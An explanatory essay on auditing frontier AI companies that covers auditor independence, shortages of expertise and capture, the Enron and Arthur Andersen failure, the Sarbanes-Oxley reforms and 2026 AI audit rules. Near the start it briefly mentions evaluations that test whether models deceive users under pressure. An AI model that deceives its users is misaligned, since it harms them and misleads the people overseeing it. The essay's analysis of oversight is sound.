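# Auditor independence, expertise shortages and capture in frontier AI audits

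## What makes an audit of a frontier AI company trustworthy

An audit of a frontier AI company is an outside party's check of what the company claims and does about safety and security. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable available. The auditor compares a company's claims and practices with stated criteria, such as a published safety policy or a legal requirement, using internal documents, unreleased models and staff interviews that the public cannot see. Customers, investors, insurers and legislators cannot check these things themselves, so they rely on the auditor's conclusions. Accountants call the confidence they get from an audit "assurance".

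Company accounts have had outside auditors since the nineteenth century, but AI auditing is very young. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, although a growing field of narrower outside testing did. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat, though their account of current practice is often unflattering to the testers. Stan (2026) later reported, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

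Anyone can establish whether a company has hired an auditor. Whether the audit deserves belief is a harder matter.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack software or whether it deceives its users under pressure. An audit examines the company that developed the model, and may include evaluations. It might check whether the developer ran the tests it promised to run, whether managers followed their own published rule when they released the model, and whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

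A certificate is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard, usually for a limited period. It reduces the result of an earlier assessment to a pass. This suits products that stay the same, but AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold.

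Audits also differ in thoroughness, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks querying a model through its programming interface, reads a limited set of internal papers and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can reveal obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but it will miss deliberate concealment. An audit at the next level takes months. Auditors interview staff in several departments and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They can catch a developer that published only its favourable results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels aim to catch deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible yet, so an audit described as "independent" is probably not designed to detect it.

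### What an auditor might examine

An auditor may begin with the models, testing the version on sale, a version with the safety filters switched off (to learn what happens if the filters fail), and models that only the developer's own staff use. Security checks may cover who can access the weights, how the company verifies those people, and how well it guards its training servers. Auditors may also examine how the company uses its computing hardware, because unexplained computing time could point to an undisclosed training run. They may review decision-making by asking who can approve a release, who can stop one, what the incident records contain, and whether staff describe the process the same way the policy does.

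An audit should cover all of this because an auditor who assesses one part correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. A developer's flagship chatbot may have strong safeguards while a preview version for business partners has weak ones. Engineers may relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Or the public product may have careful access controls while the training servers are less protected, so a thief can steal the weights and run the model without safeguards.

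Audits so far have been much narrower. Most outside testers had the same access as any member of the public, and those with greater access focused on what models can do. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

### Who does the work

Four kinds of organisation are in or near this field.

- **Specialist evaluators**, most of them non-profits, do much of the testing that involves private access. METR has reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, and because it saw the unredacted text it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models, SecureBio for biological risks.
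- **Government institutes**, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They have found safety problems that developers then fixed.
- **Security assessors** check networks, access controls and procedures against established standards. This trade is mature, but its standard methods were not designed around threats peculiar to AI, such as tampering with training data. One such firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive criticised the White House deal in Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune that disclosed the firm's commercial interest.
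- **Accounting firms** have long experience of handling confidential records and reaching formal opinions. Brundage and colleagues list them as potential providers and suggest that large professional firms team up with AI specialists.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, names three functions for outside assessors. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

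The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work without replacing it, and its account does not cover broader auditing or checks of legal compliance. It describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. That is a sensible way to buy technical help, but it falls well short of an audit because the company under examination decides when the examination happens and how deep it goes. Supplementation is hardly a check at all, since an expert who designs a developer's biological tests is taking part in the developer's own work, however useful the tests may be. None of the three functions, as the Forum defines them, requires anyone to tell the public what the assessor found.

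### Finding a breach and reporting it

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo supplied the standard way of thinking about this. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For an AI audit the breach might be a skipped safety test or an unguarded copy of the weights. In symbols:

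audit quality = P(finds the breach) × P(reports the breach, given that it found it)

As an invented example, suppose one auditor is loyal to the public but unskilled, so it finds 25% of serious breaches and reports 96% of those. A second auditor is highly skilled but depends on the client for its income, so it finds 80% of serious breaches and reports 30% of those. Each auditor reports 24% of all serious breaches.

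| Auditor | Finds the breach | Reports it once found | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal but unskilled | 25% | 96% | 24% |
| Skilled but dependent | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Skilled and independent | 80% | 96% | 77% |

If the unskilled auditor and the dependent auditor each examined 100 companies that each had a serious breach, the public would hear about 24 of the breaches in either case. The unskilled auditor would miss 75 and withhold one, while the dependent auditor would miss only 20 but withhold 56.

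The two auditors have equal scores but need different improvements. Training that doubles the unskilled auditor's chance of finding a breach, to 50%, raises its quality to 48%, whereas reporting every breach it finds would raise it only to 25%. For the dependent auditor, doubling its willingness to report would raise quality to 48%, whereas perfect skill would raise it only to 30%. A company or government that spends its whole budget on an auditor's stronger factor will do little to improve the audit.

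The same arithmetic shows roughly how much a clean report should reassure an insurer. Say the insurer believes that 30% of developers have a serious breach, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean report from either of the auditors with a 24% chance of reporting a breach should lower the insurer's estimate only to about 25%. A clean report from the skilled and independent auditor should lower it to about 9%.

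DeAngelo's measure leaves out the benefit of reporting problems privately. If the dependent auditor tells its clients about the 80 problems, they may well fix some. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes. A dependent auditor can therefore make a developer safer while giving everyone else a poor guide to how safe it is. Whether that counts as a good audit depends on who needs it, and it doesn't for an outsider deciding what to believe.

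The phrase about the market's estimation also matters because nobody observes the two probabilities directly, so outsiders infer them from an auditor's reputation and record. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) criticized several links in DeAngelo's wider argument as very vague, particularly the one between an auditor's financial stake in its reputation and its chance of discovering anything. That objection doesn't undermine the definition, which only separates two ways an auditor can fail and doesn't establish what causes either.

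Evidence from failed financial audits suggests that an auditor's independence and the quality of its work both matter. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) examines 141 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits against auditors. The most common allegation, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had failed to gather enough sound evidence. Lack of independence from the client was alleged in 122. These are allegations, nearly all of which ended in settlement, and one case usually contains several, so the counts cannot rank the causes of audit failure, but they do make it hard to treat independence as the whole problem.

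Rajgopal and colleagues also compare DeAngelo's definition with a later rival from DeFond and Zhang (2014), which equates audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. Under that definition, an auditor must do more than catch breaches. It is also harder to apply to AI, where people have not agreed what a high-quality safety report contains. Rajgopal and colleagues tested the usual indicators of a bad audit and found that the most consistent was a restatement, where the company later had to correct its published accounts. Safety claims have no established equivalent, so outsiders have little record from which to estimate either probability in DeAngelo's definition.

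### Where expertise, payment and staff moves come in

A shortage of experts limits what an audit can find. Few people can design a test that draws out a model's hidden abilities, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist workforce is probably a few hundred people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Poor access also limits findings, because an expert who cannot see the training servers is no more likely than a novice to spot a security weakness in them.

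Payment mainly limits what an auditor reports. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to soften this year's findings, and so does an unpaid evaluator that wants early access to the next model. Developers may also bargain over the text. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a second-hand account of Reuters reporting from October 2026, describes both companies seeking control over what outside evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protection for confidential information. Some cuts surely do protect confidential information, but a reader of the finished report cannot tell which ones.

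Money can also make an auditor less likely to find problems. An auditor that would rather not discover a problem can run fewer tests or accept a scope that excludes it, and then honestly report everything it found. Some of the 200 cases of thin evidence may have arisen this way.

Staff moves between developers and audit bodies can strengthen or weaken an audit. A former employee of a developer knows which logs to request and which assurances to doubt, so hiring one can raise the chance of finding a breach. But that person may own shares in the old employer or have close friends on the team under review. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a motive to soften criticism. When developers hire away an audit body's best testers, the remaining staff find fewer problems.

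### Independence and capture

The accounting profession requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if money, loyalty and fear of losing work do not affect their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that judgement. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, the International Federation of Accountants' guide to the profession's international ethics code, describes the first as a state of mind free from influence and the second using the test of a "reasonable and informed third party".

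An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent the auditor appears. A scrupulous auditor whose spouse holds shares in the developer may report every breach, but outsiders will still discount the report, with some justification, because they cannot know the auditor's motives. Another auditor may have no shares or consulting contract and pass every check on paper, yet be quietly seeking a job at the company.

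The code sorts threats to independence into five kinds, and all of them carry over to AI:

- **Self-interest:** the auditor owns shares in the developer.
- **Self-review:** it helped to design the safety tests that it now has to judge.
- **Advocacy:** it has agreed to defend the developer's conduct in court or before a regulator.
- **Familiarity:** its lead tester used to work alongside the people under review.
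- **Intimidation:** the developer hints that a harsh report will end the auditor's access to new models.

IFAC notes that no safeguard is enough for some threats to an auditor's independence, and international standards forbid auditors to hold a financial interest in an audit client. For lesser threats, the usual safeguard is a review by a knowledgeable and impartial colleague. This is easier to arrange in accountancy than in frontier AI, where most of the knowledgeable people have worked for or with the same few companies.

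Capture occurs when an auditor, or a body that oversees auditors, comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to check. This can happen without a bribe, and often without anyone deciding to do it. An evaluator that can access unreleased models only through the developers' goodwill may learn over several engagements which findings cause trouble, and put its effort elsewhere. It then finds and reports less, even though its conflict-of-interest declarations can remain accurate.

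## What went wrong at Arthur Andersen and what the law changed

Much of today's US law on auditor independence is a response to the failure of Enron, a Houston gas pipeline operator that had become an energy trader. Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its share price had fallen from $90 in August 2000 to 26 cents, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron since 1985 and had approved its accounts for every year from 1997 to 2000. In November 2001 Enron announced that it would have to correct the accounts for all four years.

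### The Enron account

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. These figures come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which drew on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron (the checks a company runs on its own books), and its staff worked with Enron's day to day and helped design complicated transactions from the start. Enron called this an "integrated audit". Most of Enron's directors found the arrangement reassuring, but the outside experts who testified to the subcommittee condemned it because it left Andersen auditing its own work.

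Some of that work concerned partnerships that Enron executives ran. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, managed two called LJM1 and LJM2, and his subordinate Michael Kopper managed a third, Chewco. Enron used them to keep debts off its balance sheet and hide losses. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board commissioned, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its audit fees.

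Several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen, including its compliant chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its best-known internal critic, Sherron Watkins. Powers and colleagues described Causey's judgements as going "well beyond the aggressive", mostly with Andersen's agreement. Watkins warned Enron's chairman in August 2001 that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. She had once worked for David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account, and Fox News (2015) reported that she also took her concerns to a friend at Andersen.

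Andersen's partners knew that the account was dangerous and put Enron in the firm's "maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior partners met, discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length, and decided to keep Enron as a client. A week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the accounts and the auditor, that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would issue a clean opinion. According to Powers and colleagues, Andersen did not pass on its partners' serious reservations.

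Carl Bass had voiced such reservations since 1999. He belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes emails in which Bass objected to Enron counting income from certain deals and backing derivative contracts with its own shares. Enron's executives complained about him to Duncan. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes a note in which an Andersen executive wrote, "Client sees need to replace Carl". In March 2001 Andersen removed Bass from his Enron oversight role. Enron's directors later told Senate investigators that they had not known about his removal.

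### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) describes what happened next. By early September 2001 Andersen had formed a crisis team for Enron. On 9 October Nancy Temple, one of its lawyers, noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". At a training meeting the next day, Michael Odom, a partner responsible for Duncan's work, urged 89 employees, ten of whom worked on Enron, to follow the firm's document policy. He said it would be "great" if papers were destroyed under the policy before somebody sued.

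Andersen learned on 19 October that the SEC had asked Enron for documents. On 23 October Duncan told the Enron team to comply with the document policy, and the team began destroying paper and electronic files in large quantities. But the policy forbade destroying documents when litigation was threatened. The shredding went on until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

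At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2002, investigators said they had not found any employee who objected to the shredding. In the Supreme Court's account, two did, at least mildly. A partner told Duncan that it "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to shred documents, and a forensic investigator cautioned him after watching him start to destroy a document marked "smoking gun".

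A federal grand jury indicted Andersen in March 2002 for corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from official proceedings. Duncan, whom the firm had fired, pleaded guilty to witness tampering. The trial jury deadlocked after seven days and convicted the firm after three more. In August the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy revoked Andersen's licence to practise in the state.

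The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The judge had also, at the prosecutors' insistence, dropped the word "dishonestly" from the definition of acting corruptly. The justices held that the crime required people to know they were doing wrong, and that the destruction of documents had to relate to a proceeding those people had in mind.

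The reversal of Andersen's conviction did not clear the firm. Legal experts told the New York Times that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. The firm was not retried, and in December 2005 the Fifth Circuit returned the case to the trial court so that the government could move to dismiss it (*United States v. Andersen, LLP*, 2005). Because the charge concerned documents, neither the verdict nor the reversal established whether the audits were honest.

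### How much is known about motive

Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients, and its consulting fees overtook its audit fees in 1999. According to the email summarising the February 2001 meeting, which congressional investigators released, partners speculated that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year and were not troubled by the amount provided the type of work was acceptable. They justified keeping Enron on the grounds that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. The email does not record any partner saying that the firm should approve bad accounting to save its fees.

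Others linked Andersen's conduct to its interest in keeping Enron as a client. According to K&L Gates' *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*, prosecutors alleged that Andersen ordered the shredding to protect itself and its largest account. At the Senate hearing, Susan Collins reasoned that an auditor earning more than $40 million a year from a client was unlikely to tell the audit committee that it lacked independence. Both inferences are plausible, and the best support for them is Bass's removal, because Enron's displeasure led Andersen to change who reviewed Enron's accounting.

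The inference is weaker for the firm as a whole than for the people on the account. Andersen's worldwide revenue exceeded $9 billion a year, so Enron supplied less than 1% of it, whereas Duncan's career depended largely on that one client. The shredding may have had a different motive. In June 2001 Andersen had settled with the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, paying a fine and accepting a court order against further violations, so another proven failure could have cost the firm far more than Enron's fees.

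Those who gave evidence against Andersen also had their own interests at stake. Powers and colleagues concluded that the firm had failed to give objective accounting judgement, but they saw only some of its working papers and took their accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor. They also said that Andersen had refused to cooperate, which Andersen (2002) called "completely false". Enron's directors said that Andersen had never told them of its concerns, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected much of that claim. Once or twice a year from 1999, Andersen had told the audit committee that Enron's accounting carried high risk, and in one briefing it said that some practices were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. No director asked for a second opinion. However, Andersen did not recommend a change, and the committee's chairman recalled its usual message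 as reassuring.

An auditor that depends on its client may raise concerns privately but withhold them from the public. Andersen gave a softened warning in private to a group that was content to ignore it, then gave the public a clean opinion. An AI auditor whose only duty is to brief the developer's board could do the same.

### Poor work and weak rules

Some of Andersen's failures look more like incompetence than a lack of independence, and Chewco is the clearest example. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave a partnership like Chewco off its balance sheet if an independent outsider controlled it and contributed at least 3% of its capital, with that money at risk. Chewco had $383 million in capital, so it needed $11.49 million from outsiders.

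The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* alleges that Barclays Bank lent nearly all of the $11.49 million. Kopper and an associate invested about $125,000 and recovered it within days through a $141,000 management fee. An Enron-controlled partnership also put about $6.6 million into reserve accounts that protected the bank. Even if everything else counted as real outside investment, only $4.9 million, or about 1.3%, was at risk. Chewco also failed the control test because Kopper worked for Enron. Correcting the error added $711 million of hidden debt to Enron's reported debt for 1997.

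Powers and colleagues attributed the Chewco mistake to faulty structuring or a basic accounting error. Andersen admitted misjudging a different partnership transaction and told Congress that it had made "honest errors", in the words of Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said that Enron had withheld information about Chewco. That may be true, but the SEC later imposed a three-year bar on Thomas Bauer, a partner on the Enron team, for failing to exercise due care despite "numerous red flags", according to CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron*.

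Bass's record shows why independence isn't enough. The client wanted him removed for being too critical, but the Texas board revoked his licence and Bauer's in 2008 over the audits of 1997 and 1998. The SEC had not disciplined Bass, and some accounting academics thought the revocation absurd. Yet even the administrative judges who had recommended letting both men continue to practise found "serious mistakes in professional judgment", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas court rejects accountants open meetings act claims*.

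Weak accounting rules also helped Enron. A partnership could be funded 97% by debt and still count as separate from Enron, as long as the other 3% was outside equity. Standard-setters replaced this 3% test in 2003. Enron also traded in markets for which accountants had written few specific rules. But weak rules only partly explain what happened, because the Chewco partnership failed even the 3% test.

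Andersen's handling of the Raptors, four vehicles that Enron set up with LJM2, is harder to explain by ignorance. The Raptors appeared to insure Enron against losses on its investments, but they depended on Enron's own shares to pay. When some of them could not cover what they owed, Duncan's team let Enron combine the vehicles' results so that the total looked positive. Andersen's own experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen seems to have missed the breach at Chewco, and to have found one in the Raptors without reporting it in time.

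### What Congress changed, and what it left alone

Before Enron, government agencies and professional bodies shared the regulation of auditors (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and the large firms reviewed one another's work. In June 2002 the SEC proposed a new oversight board under its existing powers, one of three competing plans compared in the Congressional Research Service's *Enron*. Congress instead created the board by statute in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July 2002, six weeks after the Andersen verdict.

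| Subject | What the Act requires | How it would have applied to Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies | An outside body would have examined Andersen's work |
| Consulting | An auditor may not sell its audit clients eight named kinds of service, including bookkeeping, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems | Andersen would have had to give up its internal audit work |
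| Long service | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an account after five years | Duncan took over in 1997, so he could have stayed for the 2001 audit |
| Staff moves | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit within the past year | Causey had left Andersen years before he became accounting chief |
| Appointment | A committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | Enron already had an audit committee, but one member took consulting fees |

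Congress also required auditors to report on a company's internal financial controls and created a new crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. Judging whether the consulting ban and rotation improved audits requires later evidence, but the Enron column already suggests that several of the rules were narrower than the problem. The eight banned services do not expressly include advice on structuring a transaction, for which Andersen charged $5.7 million, although the PCAOB can add to the list. Auditors may also sell tax advice if the audit committee approves. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had recommended a ban on all consulting for audit clients.

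The PCAOB gets its funding from a compulsory levy on listed companies, scaled to their market value, so an audit firm can't threaten its overseer's budget by taking its business elsewhere. But the audited company still pays its auditor directly, and its board's audit committee still chooses the firm. Congress ordered a study of making companies change audit firms periodically, but did not require it.

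Enron's audit committee gives some reason to doubt the choice of audit committees as the main safeguard. Its chairman was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. The committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year. Yet none of the members Senate investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen, and the chairman rarely had contact with the firm outside official meetings.

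The Act would have barred Wakeham from the committee unless he gave up the $6,000 a month that Enron paid him for consulting. It would not have barred two other members merely because their employers received donations from Enron. If the same rule applied to AI audits, a developer could satisfy it with well-qualified, formally independent directors who never ask the auditor difficult questions.

### From five large firms to four

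Clients had begun to leave Andersen before the indictment, and they left much faster afterwards. The firm stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August 2002, so when the Supreme Court reversed its conviction nearly three years later, it was too late to revive the firm. It is hard to say how much of the collapse was due to the criminal charge and how much to the firm's already ruined reputation. Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers took over most of its large clients.

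After Andersen collapsed, a multinational company that needed a very large auditor had at most four to choose from, and often fewer in practice. The law bars auditors from selling certain consulting services to companies they audit, so a firm that sells a company those services must stop before it can become its auditor. If one of the four firms is the current auditor and two others sell the company banned services, only one alternative is left. If another large firm closed, some companies would have no alternative.

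Andersen's collapse weakened the threat of severe punishment. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case in return for $456 million, restrictions on the firm's tax business and an outside monitor. They may have had several reasons, but after Andersen they knew that an indictment alone might destroy the firm and the jobs of thousands of innocent people. Large audit firms know this too, so they have less reason to fear the heaviest penalties.

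Frontier AI auditing starts with a similar shortage, since very few organisations can do the work. A government that licenses AI auditors will need penalties that hurt a firm without closing it. It will also need another auditor able to take over if it does have to close a firm.

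## Checking what current rules demand of an AI auditor

AI auditing does not yet have an equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In December 2026 the United States had one state law whose audits start in 2028, one proposed federal law, and a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House. A company could call an audit under any of these independent, but the word would mean something different under each.

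The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have comparable safety laws, but the audit requirement has "no analog" in either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislators had removed an audit requirement from their bill.

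Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would create a yearly compliance audit for large developers. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois Act among the state laws the bill aims to displace, so if Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

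The voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment | White House accord |
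|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Appointment and payment | Developer appoints and pays | Developer appoints and pays | Developer appoints; no rule on fees | Company hires the auditor |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no result-dependent fees | Same as Illinois | Left to regulations | No rule |
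| Competence | "Demonstrated competence" and experience of using frontier safety experts | Same as Illinois | Government reviews methods and staff qualifications before licensing | No rule |
| Consulting | No rule | No rule | Left to regulations | No rule |
| Staff moves | No waiting period; report lists staff conflicts | Same as Illinois | Left to regulations, which must make IVOs audit their own staff and leaders | No rule |
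| Disclosure | Developer publishes a redacted report | Same, and government gets the unredacted text | Government and developer receive the report together; developer publishes a redacted copy | A board committee receives the report |
| Oversight of the auditor | None in the audit clause | None in the audit clause | A licence that the government can revoke | None |

### An auditor by 31 December

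The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external "auditor or evaluator" assesses them too. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

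This order is awkward because an audit could check the companies against the minimum standards, but those are due a month after the companies hire their auditors. A committee that first meets in late January cannot have chosen an auditor hired in December. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its December commitment by signing a contract, even if the auditor has done no work.

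Desai complained in November that the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from accreditation, one of the proposed remedies, but the complaint seems right. Mascellino's account of the accord contains none of these details either, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire a specialist to test one model's hacking ability without anyone examining how managers approve releases.

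A company that wants its December appointment to be credible can put the missing terms in the auditor's contract. It could start by copying the Illinois rules on financial ties and report contents, about a year before they take effect.

### Keeping promises and making adequate ones

An Illinois auditor will decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks and public reports. A framework is the developer's own published account of how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as protecting unreleased model weights, but it does not set the level of protection, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

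The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different part of the Act. An auditor might still notice a missing report, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is similar in scope, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Act's IVO assessment is much more ambitious, because an IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, and it would also cover models that only the developer's own staff use.

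Most outsiders want that judgement, but it is hard to audit because there is no agreed method for weighing a model's medical or economic benefits against a small chance of mass death. An IVO that expects large benefits could honestly accept a danger that a more pessimistic IVO would reject. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether an IVO was sincerely optimistic or had skewed its judgement to keep a client. Developers would also have every reason to hire the optimistic IVO.

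### Who chooses the auditor

Under all of these arrangements, the developer chooses its own auditor. In Illinois, it "shall annually retain" a third party, and the FRONTIER Act uses similar words for both compliance auditors and IVOs. Neither text requires independent directors to make the appointment.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of IVOs favour private bodies because they think legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Under their model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations, which compete to check developers against those outcomes. Supporters expect this competition to improve the technical standards and keep them current.

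The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which rewards verifiers for pleasing developers. The essay is promoting an alternative, compulsory insurance, but its objection doesn't depend on the case for insurance. Competition improves a service by the standards of whoever chooses the supplier, and a developer may value a quick, friendly assessment more than a thorough one. A licence can set a minimum standard but can't make developers prefer an IVO that exceeds it.

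The FRONTIER Act would give the government some way around the developer's choice of IVO. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would license the IVOs, could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. The wording appears to let the Under Secretary direct any licensed IVO to do this, including one the developer did not pick. The provision does not settle who would pay for the extra assessment.

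Some states have tried or considered legal incentives for developers to seek verification voluntarily. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multiyear pilot that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to AI Frontiers, their certification would help companies in court without shielding them completely. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded developers from injury and damage claims if they met an accredited private body's standards. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach. A legal benefit of this kind makes a pass more valuable to the company paying for the assessment, which increases the pressure on the verifier to grant one.

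### What a ban on financial interest catches

Illinois and the FRONTIER compliance audit share two rules about money, almost word for word. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.

The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer and the developer from owning part of the auditor. The second case could plausibly arise in a young industry, where a rich AI company might invest in a start-up that tests models. The fee rule prevents the developer from paying a bonus for a clean report or holding back the last instalment because the report is critical.

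Neither text defines "financial interest". Accountants usually mean shares, bonds, loans and similar stakes. On that reading, many other ties escape:

| Arrangement | Likely result under the two rules |
|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in the developer | Banned |
| The developer owns a stake in the audit firm | Banned |
| The developer pays a bonus for a clean report | Banned |
| The developer's parent company owns a stake in the audit firm | Unclear: the clause names only the developer and the third party |
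| The lead tester personally owns shares in the developer | Unclear, but the auditor must disclose staff conflicts |
| The audit firm also sells the developer safety consulting | Probably allowed |
| The auditor hopes that the developer will hire it again next year | Allowed |

Illinois's legislators could easily have covered a developer's parent company in the Act's rule about financial interests. The Act already defines "affiliate" and includes affiliates' revenue in the test for which developers are large enough to need an audit, but the rule about financial interests does not mention affiliates.

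It is less certain whether an auditor may also sell consulting to its client. A court could decide that an auditor earning large consulting fees has a financial interest in the client. But the same clause lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services", so earning fees from the client is not enough to count as a forbidden interest. Unless the legislature or a court narrows the word "services", a firm could reasonably argue that consulting fees are allowed too.

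The largest omission is the auditor's hope of renewal. In a hypothetical example, an auditor makes $1 million profit a year from a developer and believes it has a 90% chance of keeping the work after a clean report and a 50% chance after a critical one. Criticism therefore costs it $400,000 in expected profit next year, even though this year's fee is the same either way. If the contract promised renewal in return for a clean report, a court might treat next year's fee as a payment that depends on the result, but an unspoken understanding contains no such promise.

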